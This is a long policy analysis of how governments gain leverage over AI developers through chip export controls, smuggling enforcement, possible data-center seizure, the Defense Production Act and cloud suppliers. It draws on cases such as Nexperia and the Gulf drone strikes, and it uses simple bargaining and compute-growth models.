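The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 applied export law to people using a model, which was new and legally doubtful. The department's controls on AI chips, which developers need to train and run large models, are older and much easier to defend, because a chip sent to China is plainly an export. They let the US keep a foreign developer from buying most of the world's best chips. But they work slowly, because the developer keeps the chips it already has, and they give the US almost no power over American developers.

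### The supply chain

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, and only a few companies design chips that are good enough. Epoch AI tracks the chip sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026), and all of them except Huawei are American.

The American designers rely mainly on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. It can pack transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations, more tightly than its rivals can. In a comparison of Nvidia and Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million transistors per square millimeter. The best process that SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, has in mass production fits 113 million.

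TSMC owes part of this lead to machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. SMIC has to use older machines and print some layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI doubts that China will have advanced machines of its own before 2030.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US make nearly all of it. In 2026, a shortage of this memory is the main limit on Huawei's output.

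Most of these companies are outside the US, but under the "foreign direct product rule", US export controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, which includes practically all advanced chips. TSMC therefore needs an American license to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese company.

### Weaponized interdependence

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponized interdependence" for what a state can do with a position like this. International networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because everyone gains from using the same payment system or the same chip factory. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the September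 11 attacks, the US searched SWIFT's records for terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks, which made it hard for Iran to collect payment for its oil.

Export license applications show US officials who is buying chips, how many, and where they will go. Officials can keep the chips from a buyer by refusing the license.

Online platforms ran on ordinary servers that many manufacturers sold, so they did not depend on anything quite like export-controlled chips. Their nearest equivalent to a chip supplier was the app store, since Apple and Google control how nearly everyone installs apps on a phone. Moraes at first ordered both companies to remove X. If he had kept that order, it would have applied only in Brazil, whereas a developer that cannot buy chips has a weaker product everywhere it sells.

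### From a ban to licenses

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It set a performance limit for the chips, and Nvidia soon designed slower versions for China that fell just below it. A year later the bureau tightened the limit, barred sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world and began requiring licenses for sales to about forty more countries, including the Gulf states. It restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. By then Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign-made stacks of it, which Epoch AI thinks was enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips.

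In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader scheme that sorted countries into tiers. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each country in the middle tier, which ranged from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could import advanced chips equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s over three years. The H100 dates from 2022 and is a common unit for comparing chips. Each country's allowance equaled about 4 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the world's largest. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

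The Trump administration preferred to approve large sales one at a time, with conditions. In November 2025 it allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if they met security and reporting requirements. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, an older chip than its best, to approved customers in China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Rules issued in January 2026 required a US laboratory to test the chips first and limited Nvidia's shipments to China to half of what it sold to American customers. By March Nvidia was starting up production of H200s for China (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

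The administration tightened chip export controls again in November 2026, amid reports that large numbers of chips had been reaching China illegally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau thinks buyers there are especially likely to pass them on. The rule also covers foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the repeal includes the entry that had put model weights on the control list.

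Congress may leave the administration less room to change course. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass three export-control bills by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write into law a ban of at least 18 months on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. Another, the MATCH Act, would stop ASML from selling China the older machines that SMIC depends on.

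### Whom the controls reach

The US has hardly tried to bargain with Chinese developers. DeepSeek could not get Blackwell chips by changing its privacy policy or promising anything else. The export controls are meant to keep Chinese companies behind, and a company that cannot get them lifted has no reason to make concessions.

Host states are different because they want chips for their data centers and have something to offer in return. Under pressure from Washington, Malaysia began requiring permits to ship American AI chips in 2025, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The G42 and Humain licenses came with security conditions. In the November rule, the bureau also warns that it will consider import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

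Brazil's place in that rule shows how chips change a state's position. In 2024, its Supreme Court made X comply with all its demands. In 2026, a Brazilian company needs the US government's permission to import chips for a large AI data center. An American company building one in Brazil doesn't need permission, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. That exemption will probably leave American companies in control of more of the computing power in all five countries.

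An American developer needs no export license to buy chips at home, so when the US government wanted something from Anthropic, it had to use other means: a supply-chain risk designation in March and an export control on the models themselves in June. A Chinese developer that buys chips inside the US doesn't need a license either. McGuire calls this a loophole and gives the example of Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker that is on a US blacklist.

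Only the US is in a position to use the chip supply aggressively. Other supplier states could in principle put pressure on American developers, since Nvidia could not make its best chips without TSMC's factories or South Korean memory, and OpenAI and Anthropic would soon run short of chips. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the US for their defense, and their chipmakers depend on American customers. Either government would lose more by cutting off supply than it could hope to win from a developer.

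### How quickly a cutoff works

A developer's computing power comes from all the chips it has bought that still work. Export controls can stop it from buying more, but they don't take away the ones it already has. South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek had the same limit, since it stopped new downloads while people who already had the app kept using it.

Suppose a developer and its rivals each start with 100 units of computing power. The rivals' power then multiplies by 2.5 each year, while the developer can't buy any new chips. After one year the developer has 40 percent of its rivals' computing power (100 units to 250), and after two years it has 16 percent (100 to 625). The last column of the table shows a developer that evades part of the ban and multiplies its computing power by 1.5 each year.

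| Time since the cutoff | Rivals' computing power | Position of a developer with no new chips | Position of a developer that grows 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 18 days | 105 | 96% | 98% |
| 1 year | 250 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 years | 625 | 16% | 36% |

The growth rate comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. The example assumes that the rivals' total computing power grows at the same rate as these sales. This is reasonable because the total ends up growing at the same rate as sales if sales grow steadily for several years, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in total capacity over the past year at 2.6 times.

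The example also assumes that no chips wear out and that both sides improve their software equally. Chips do wear out, so the real decline would be somewhat faster. Leading developers may also grow faster than the market. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If computing power rose in line with spending, a developer cut off from new chips would fall within a year to 25 percent of its former computing power relative to Anthropic's.

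The table's second row is 18 days, the time Fable 5 was offline in June. Anthropic lost all the revenue from its best product during that time, whereas a ban on new chips would have reduced its relative position by about 4 percent. A chip ban is therefore a poor way to win a quick dispute, because the damage builds up over months and the developer has time to find other suppliers, legal or not.

### Smuggling

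Many restricted chips have reached China despite export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. The low estimate is close to what indictments and investigative reporting already document, so smuggling is unlikely to be a small problem.

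The biggest known cases involve servers, the finished computers that contain the chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese customers, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The indictment did not name Super Micro.

Trade statistics suggest that many servers reach China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* treats the gap as a sign of smuggling. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but seldom by a factor of six. Malaysia has begun to enforce its new permit rule. In October 2026 it announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million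 worth of servers declared as electrical components. The seizure was worth less than half a percent of the $3.2 billion gap.

C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, also found smaller routes. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months as part of larger equipment contracts. Fifty shipments worth $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

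C4ADS also looked into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. In October 2023 the bureau had barred sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, as McGuire recounts from press reports, Megaspeed's shares passed to a new Singapore entity, and within days Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, though it had no customers and little money. Alibaba then signed up as its main customer, and Megaspeed borrowed enough to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. It needed no license because on paper it was Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers.

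It is still unclear how many of those chips went to China and how many stayed in Southeast Asia for Chinese companies to use remotely. Before November 2026, remote use was not clearly illegal.

Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on December 3. He admitted that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but said the problem arose after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers. In his prepared statement, he said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

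Huang also said that no company could stop smuggling alone, and he is probably right. A seller can check its own customer, but it has little control over that customer's buyers and gains nothing from losing the sale. Nvidia has developed Fleet Intelligence, a system to help verify where its chips are, but Huang conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. If they did, the US could track chips for years after their sale, which would give it much more of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

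### What Chinese developers have managed

Chinese developers complain of the shortage. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. In December 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged that its new V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it.

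ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total computing power. The first, based on a count of chips, is 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The second, based on a guess at how much work Chinese companies do with those chips, is 2.8 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 alone.

Huawei can't make up the difference soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's number. Each is far weaker than an Nvidia chip, so together they amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Around a third of these chips use foreign memory that Huawei has stockpiled or that smugglers have brought in. The stockpile is likely to run out this year, and if Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through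 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the company's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Huawei's software is a further handicap. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

Yet Chinese developers have released models only months behind the American ones, a much smaller gap than their share of the world's chips would suggest. One reason is that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power is more than a tenth as good. Chinese developers have also become very good at making do with less computing power, and they can train their models on the answers of American ones. Some also seem to have had better chips than the rules allow. *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese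 AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models.

The controls are therefore hard to judge by the models Chinese developers release. A strong model might mean that its developer needed fewer chips than American officials thought, or that it had more chips than they thought. Nobody can observe what the same developer would have built with as many chips as it could afford. The evidence on chip quantities is much better, and it suggests that Chinese companies have far less computing power than they would have bought without the controls.

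### Do the controls speed up substitutes?

Critics of export controls say the controls help Huawei in the long run. A Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to put up with Huawei's. If it can't, it has to make Huawei's chips work, and every fault it finds helps Huawei improve them. Nvidia's software became so good partly because the leading AI companies spent years pushing it to its limits. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could benefit in the same way, although the process has barely begun.

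Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats as unverified. If it is true, Chinese developers can already train large models without Nvidia, though probably at a higher cost.

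Huang told the Senate that the US is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, and he argued for letting older chips compete abroad. He has a financial interest in selling chips, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The US could hurt a Chinese developer that relied on a steady supply of H200s by cutting off the supply, but this wouldn't affect a developer that had already switched to Huawei chips.

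The case for the controls starts with how far Huawei trails Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI roughly estimates that even if Chinese memory production grew eighteenfold by the end of 2030, Huawei would then make 12 to 18 percent as much computing power as Nvidia will in 2028. People who think AI will become dangerous or militarily decisive within a few years will not give up that lead to slow a competitor that might matter in the 2030s.

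China would probably keep looking for substitutes even if the US sold it enough chips, though the critics also assume otherwise. The Chinese government was paying for a domestic chip industry long before 2022. In 2025 its regulators told large companies to stop buying some of the weakened chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell them. The government evidently prefers a worse chip that the US cannot cut off, at least for some uses. Selling H200s might slow Huawei a little by taking away customers, but only as far as the Chinese government lets those customers buy them.

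For now, most Chinese developers would choose Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. So far, the controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers more than they have helped Huawei. That could change in the 2030s, when Huawei hopes to stack layers of transistors to get around SMIC's limits.

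The growth of substitutes matters more for bargaining than for the race. In the bargaining model, a Chinese chip half as good as Nvidia's still gives anyone who can buy it a better alternative to a deal. The US gave up most of its chance to bargain with Chinese developers when it cut them off, because they now have to plan as if they will never get American chips. It has more leverage over Malaysia and the Gulf states, which still get American chips and want to keep getting them. They would struggle to replace Nvidia with Huawei, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand in China.

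## What would a state gain by seizing a data center?

Once an American company has installed its chips in a data center abroad, the host state has power over them too. Host states tend to offer foreign companies good terms before they invest, because the companies can still choose among countries. After a company has sunk its money into a mine or refinery that it can't move, the host can raise taxes, demand a share of the business or take all of it. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls it the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments.

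No state appears to have seized a frontier developer's data center. In the US, officials have instead forced landowners to sell so that companies could build infrastructure for data centers (Collins, 2026, *70% of Americans don't want data centers built nearby*).

### More to lose than an office

Vernon's theory fits platforms poorly. X needed almost nothing on Brazilian soil, so it could close its office there in August 2024 and keep serving Brazilians until the court blocked it. A frontier data center is much closer to a mine. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the cost of SpaceX's site in Tennessee at $35.8 billion, nearly 7,000 times the fines X paid in Brazil. The site's computing hardware can draw an estimated 946 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

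Colossus 2 probably still has the most computing power of any site, but the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, now has more electrical capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates New Carlisle's capacity at 1,037 megawatts and projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These estimates rely partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, and about one in five is off by a factor of more than 1.4.

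A single site can also hold a large share of a developer's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the Indiana campus had the equivalent of about 470,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had about 1.19 million in total. That is roughly 40 percent, though it could be from 27 to 56 percent because Anthropic's total is uncertain. The share has probably fallen since, because Anthropic began renting from SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026.

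Amazon, not Anthropic, owns the campus. Cloud companies own nearly all the computing power that Anthropic and OpenAI use. If a state seized a site like this one, Amazon would lose the building and chips, and Anthropic would lose the use of them.

Most of the large sites are in the US, where most leading developers are based. Stargate UAE, which G42 owns and OpenAI is to use, is probably the biggest site planned abroad for a frontier developer. Epoch AI projects that it will have about 250,000 H100-equivalents around the end of 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028. If OpenAI's computing power keeps tripling each year, as its electrical capacity roughly did in 2024 and 2025, the site would provide about an eighth of OpenAI's total at the start of 2028. The Emirati state would hardly need to seize the site, because it backs G42 and could have it evict OpenAI.

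### The bargain before and after construction

The bargaining rule used for the platform disputes, in which each side gets its fallback plus half the surplus, shows how much construction changes the split between the state and the company. Suppose a data center costs 60 to build and then produces 100 in value, and that the company could instead make a profit of 30 in another country. Before construction, the two sides are dividing a profit of 40. The state gets nothing if the company goes elsewhere, so the surplus is 10, and the company gets its fallback of 30 plus half the surplus, or 35.

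Once the company has spent the 60, the whole 100 is at stake, and the company can save only 20 by leaving. If the state reopens the terms, it can now get 40, leaving the company with 60, which just covers what it spent.

| Situation | State's fallback | Company's fallback | State gets | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | 0 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| After construction, state can't run the site | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
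| After construction, state can run it for a value of 40 | 40 | 20 | 60 | −20 |
| State can't run the site, but losing it costs the company 40 more elsewhere | 0 | −20 | 60 | −20 |

The state does equally well in the last two rows. It can gain from being able to use the data center or to hurt the company by taking it away.

### What the state could use

A state that seized a data center would get the buildings, the power connection, the cooling equipment and the chips. The chips alone would be very valuable to a state that can't buy them. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 40 percent of the computing power that ChinaTalk counted in all of China. The state could run a publicly downloadable model or train its own.

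Keeping the site running would be harder. In a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, some fail every day, and the replacements come from the companies the state has just antagonized or from their suppliers. Updates that fix faults and security holes in the chips' software come from the same sources. The engineers who know the site might leave or refuse to work. New Carlisle would be especially hard to run because it uses Amazon's Trainium chips, and far fewer engineers outside Amazon know Trainium than know Nvidia's chips. *Buying a Data Center Doesn't Make You Sovereign* (Brinsa, 2026) suggests judging a country's control over its AI by what still runs after a foreign supplier refuses to help. By that standard, a seized data center would work for a while and then slowly get worse.

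The state might not get the developer's model. A developer can encrypt the weights stored at a site and keep the decryption key in another country, so anyone who takes the disks gets only scrambled numbers. But the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone who controls the machine while the model is running may be able to copy them.

Some newer chips offer a defense called confidential computing. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't read. The developer's server releases the decryption key only after the chip sends a signed report identifying the machine's software, and withholds it if someone has tampered with that software. The developer can withdraw the key once it hears of a raid, and when the machines lose power, the decrypted weights disappear from their memory.

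These defenses work better against hackers than against a government that holds the building and has time to take the hardware apart. Researchers with physical access have broken some designs of this kind. Developers disclose little about which sites use such protection. A state might get the weights if it planned carefully and had help from someone inside, but it probably wouldn't if it simply sent in the police.

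### What the developer would lose

The state can deny the developer its data center just by cutting the power, which takes much less skill than running the facility. If Anthropic had lost the Indiana campus at the end of 2025, it would have kept about 60 percent of its computing power. At the growth rates used earlier, a ban on new chips would take almost seven months to do as much relative damage.

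Anthropic could have kept serving customers from other sites by postponing research and the training of new models. It could not have replaced the lost chips quickly, and the White House was already worried about Anthropic's supply of computing power in April 2026. The obvious protection is to rent from several companies in several places, which Anthropic was doing more of by 2026.

The host would also lose something, but how much depends on what the data center is used for. An ordinary cloud data center runs the systems of local banks and shops, so a government that shut one down would hurt its own people, much as Brazil did when it blocked X. A campus that trains models for a foreign developer does little for the local economy from day to day, so most residents, apart from those who work there, would not notice if the government closed it.

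### Permits and power

A government can put pressure on an AI developer without seizing its data centers. Data centers need land, water and a lot of electricity, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Data center battles marking politics worldwide* (2026) describes local and national governments acting after voters objected to their use of all three. SpaceX's AI business put the gas turbines for its Colossus 2 data center just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there faster, according to Epoch AI.

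Permits give officials the most leverage while a company still wants to expand. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow from 946 to 1,531 megawatts in early 2027, so an official who could refuse the extra 585 megawatts could make a serious threat without interfering with the existing site. But the officials who issue permits are often local and care about noise and water bills. A national government in a dispute over what a model may do would first have to persuade them, and in many countries a court would object if they refused a permit for a reason unrelated to the site.

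### The Defense Production Act

Many countries let their governments requisition private property in a war or emergency, usually with compensation. The US president's power to do this is more limited. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally allowed the president to requisition property, but that part lapsed in 1953.

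The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles of the Defense Production Act still in force. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of others, Title III provides loans and subsidies, and Title VII contains general provisions. None of them provides for seizing a data center.

Title I of the Defense Production Act might give the government much of what it wanted from a data center without seizing it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the president can make a company accept contracts and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. A president could perhaps order Amazon to reserve half a campus for the military while Amazon continued to own and run it. However, the government has barely used the allocation power since the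 Korean War. The president must first find that the resource is scarce and essential, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

When Pete Hegseth raised the act with Dario Amodei on February 24, 2026, he wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, not its data centers. Rozenshtein, writing the next day, thought the legal answer depended on which version of the model Hegseth meant.

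If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without the two prohibitions in the contract, it could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that its limits were part of the product and that it sold no version without them to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power slightly favored the government.

The Pentagon's case was weaker if it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the model's safeguards. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could also have argued that the order violated the First Amendment by forcing it to express values it rejects. Even so, the government would have had a stronger case than the FBI had against Apple, because this act expressly lets the president compel companies to do business.

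The act carries criminal penalties, so Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a court to stop the order. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the law so that Trump and Hegseth could "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic didn't change its mind, and by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the supply-chain risk designation, Lawfare reported.

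Seizing a data center, like issuing an order under the act, would also have left the military relying on reluctant researchers for future versions of a model it already distrusted.

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but the Trump administration was using the act in October to try to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit might not restrain presidents much, since they can declare national emergencies fairly easily.

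### The Dutch and Nexperia

The nearest thing to a test of seizure was the Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia, which was the first use of the act since 1952, according to Evertiq (2025). The Government of the Netherlands (2025) cited serious failures in how Nexperia was run and said its products might become unavailable in an emergency. The government suspected the chief executive of trying to move assets, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity.

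The minister did not interfere with the factories, and production continued. Saha (2025) explains in *Dutch government lifts emergency controls on Nexperia* that the order stopped Nexperia from moving parts of the business, dismissing executives or making major strategic decisions without government approval. An Amsterdam court, acting on its own authority, went further. It suspended the chief executive, appointed a director with the deciding vote and transferred all but one of the company's shares to a trustee (Government of the Netherlands, 2025). Wingtech lost control of Nexperia, although the Dutch state had not nationalized the company.

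But about half of Nexperia's output was packaged at a plant in Guangdong, China, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRepublic's *Netherlands Pauses Move to Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker Nexperia* reports that in early October China banned exports of the chips Nexperia produced there. Honda and Volkswagen had to change their purchasing as shipments stalled. On November 19, after talks with China, the minister suspended the order, which had lasted 50 days, and called this a show of goodwill. The court's measures did not depend on the order. Nexperia said it would need more cooperation from its Chinese units to restore the whole supply chain.

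The US was also putting pressure on Nexperia. Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the Commerce Department had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024, and that on the day of the Dutch order it extended such restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The Dutch government said it had made its decision independently.

The Dutch did get the executive they distrusted out of his job. But they controlled the company only in Europe, and China could stop the work done in Guangdong. A state that seized an American data center would depend on American suppliers in a similar way, though shortages would take longer to hurt it. Nexperia's chips passed through Guangdong constantly, whereas a data center already has its chips and could run for months while a few of them failed each day. But the state could lose access to the developer's model at once if the developer withdrew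 the keys.

### Drone strikes in the Gulf

In early March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026) and expected a prolonged recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Banking and payment services had outages (Kahn, 2026). The US military ran an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work.

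These were ordinary cloud facilities, much smaller than the sites where developers train frontier models. Still, the strikes showed that a state other than the host or home state needs no keys, staff or legal argument to deny both of them the use of a data center. Larger campuses are even easier to find, since Epoch AI can track their construction from satellite images. The threat of a strike also weakens the host's position. A developer that thinks it may lose a Gulf site to a drone will avoid relying on it too heavily, which leaves it with less to fear from the host.

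### Is seizure too costly to threaten?

The usual objection is that no sensible government would seize a data center, because it would lose more than it gained. The most obvious loss is future investment. In the table, a company that expects the state to reopen the terms makes nothing from building there and 30 from building elsewhere, so it builds elsewhere. Companies can also protect themselves by building in stages. Stargate UAE, for example, will open with about an eighth of its planned computing power, so the Emirates will still be waiting for the rest. The temptation to seize the project grows only as it nears completion and less remains to be built.

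The home state can also retaliate, as China did over Nexperia. The US could refuse the Gulf states licenses for any more chips.

A data center becomes outdated faster than a mine, which gives a state less reason to seize it. Chile nationalized its big American-owned copper mines in 1971 and still digs copper from them. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If a state seized the world's largest data center, at that rate the largest one two years later would have about ten times its computing power. The seized chips would still be useful, though. Anthropic rents Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, and a state with no other source of advanced chips would have more reason than Anthropic to use older ones.

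These costs make outright seizure very unlikely in a country that hopes to attract more data centers. They would matter much less to a government at war, or one that the US had already cut off from chips and investment. A host could still make smaller demands, such as a higher electricity price or some free computing time for its universities, and a company that had invested billions of dollars in the site would probably agree. Vernon's theory covers both expropriation and these smaller demands, which are the more realistic danger for a developer.

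In November 2026, President Trump said he wanted to stop American companies from building AI data centers abroad (Hale 2026, *We're going to keep it all in this country*). If he succeeds, other governments will have far fewer new American sites to threaten, and even more of the developers' computing power will be within reach of the US government. Washington has had little need to seize any of that computing power so far, since a letter was enough to make Anthropic switch off two models in June.

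## Can a state reach a developer through its cloud providers and chip suppliers?

Anthropic and OpenAI own little of the computing power they use, so a government in a dispute with either company can pressure its suppliers instead. Pete Hegseth tried this on February 27, 2026, when he told every company that does business with the US military to stop dealing with Anthropic. If they had all obeyed, Anthropic would have lost nearly all its computing power. The large cloud companies kept serving it, and within a month a government lawyer conceded in court that the order had no legal effect. Governments have had more success with intermediaries when a law required those companies to act.

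### Who supplies whom

A developer's intermediaries include chip designers, data center owners, and cloud companies that resell the model to their business customers. For the leading American developers, a few companies fill most of these roles, and several of them also own shares in the developers.

| Developer | Main sources of computing power | Main corporate owners or investors | Who else sells its models |
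|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave, Google | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | Microsoft, Amazon |
| xAI | Its own data centers | SpaceX (owner), Nvidia | Microsoft, Oracle |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Their own data centers, and rented ones abroad | None with control | Other clouds, for their open-weight models |
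| DeepSeek | Mostly its own chips | Its founder's hedge fund | Many clouds, because its weights are public |
| Moonshot | Chinese cloud companies | Alibaba, Tencent | Many clouds, because its weights are public |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have put billions of dollars into Anthropic and also supply the US military. xAI depends least on other companies' clouds, but it needs Nvidia's chips, and its owner launches satellites for the Pentagon.

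The US can reach Chinese developers through cloud providers and chip suppliers only where the developers use foreign chips or rent data centers abroad. The Chinese government has little need to go through these companies because it can regulate the developers directly.

### Amazon's conflicting interests

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and it owns the Indiana campus that provided roughly 40 percent of Anthropic's computing power a year later. It sells Claude to businesses through its cloud, alongside its own Nova models. It also supplies computing power to OpenAI under a $38 billion agreement from November 2025. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sensors into one picture for troops, ran on Amazon's cloud and used Claude.

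Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents it computing capacity, so it gains when Anthropic grows. But Amazon also makes its own models and would like some of Anthropic's customers, and as a military contractor it has reason to stay on good terms with Hegseth. A government that wants something from Anthropic can appeal to any of these interests, but it can't be sure which one Amazon will put first.

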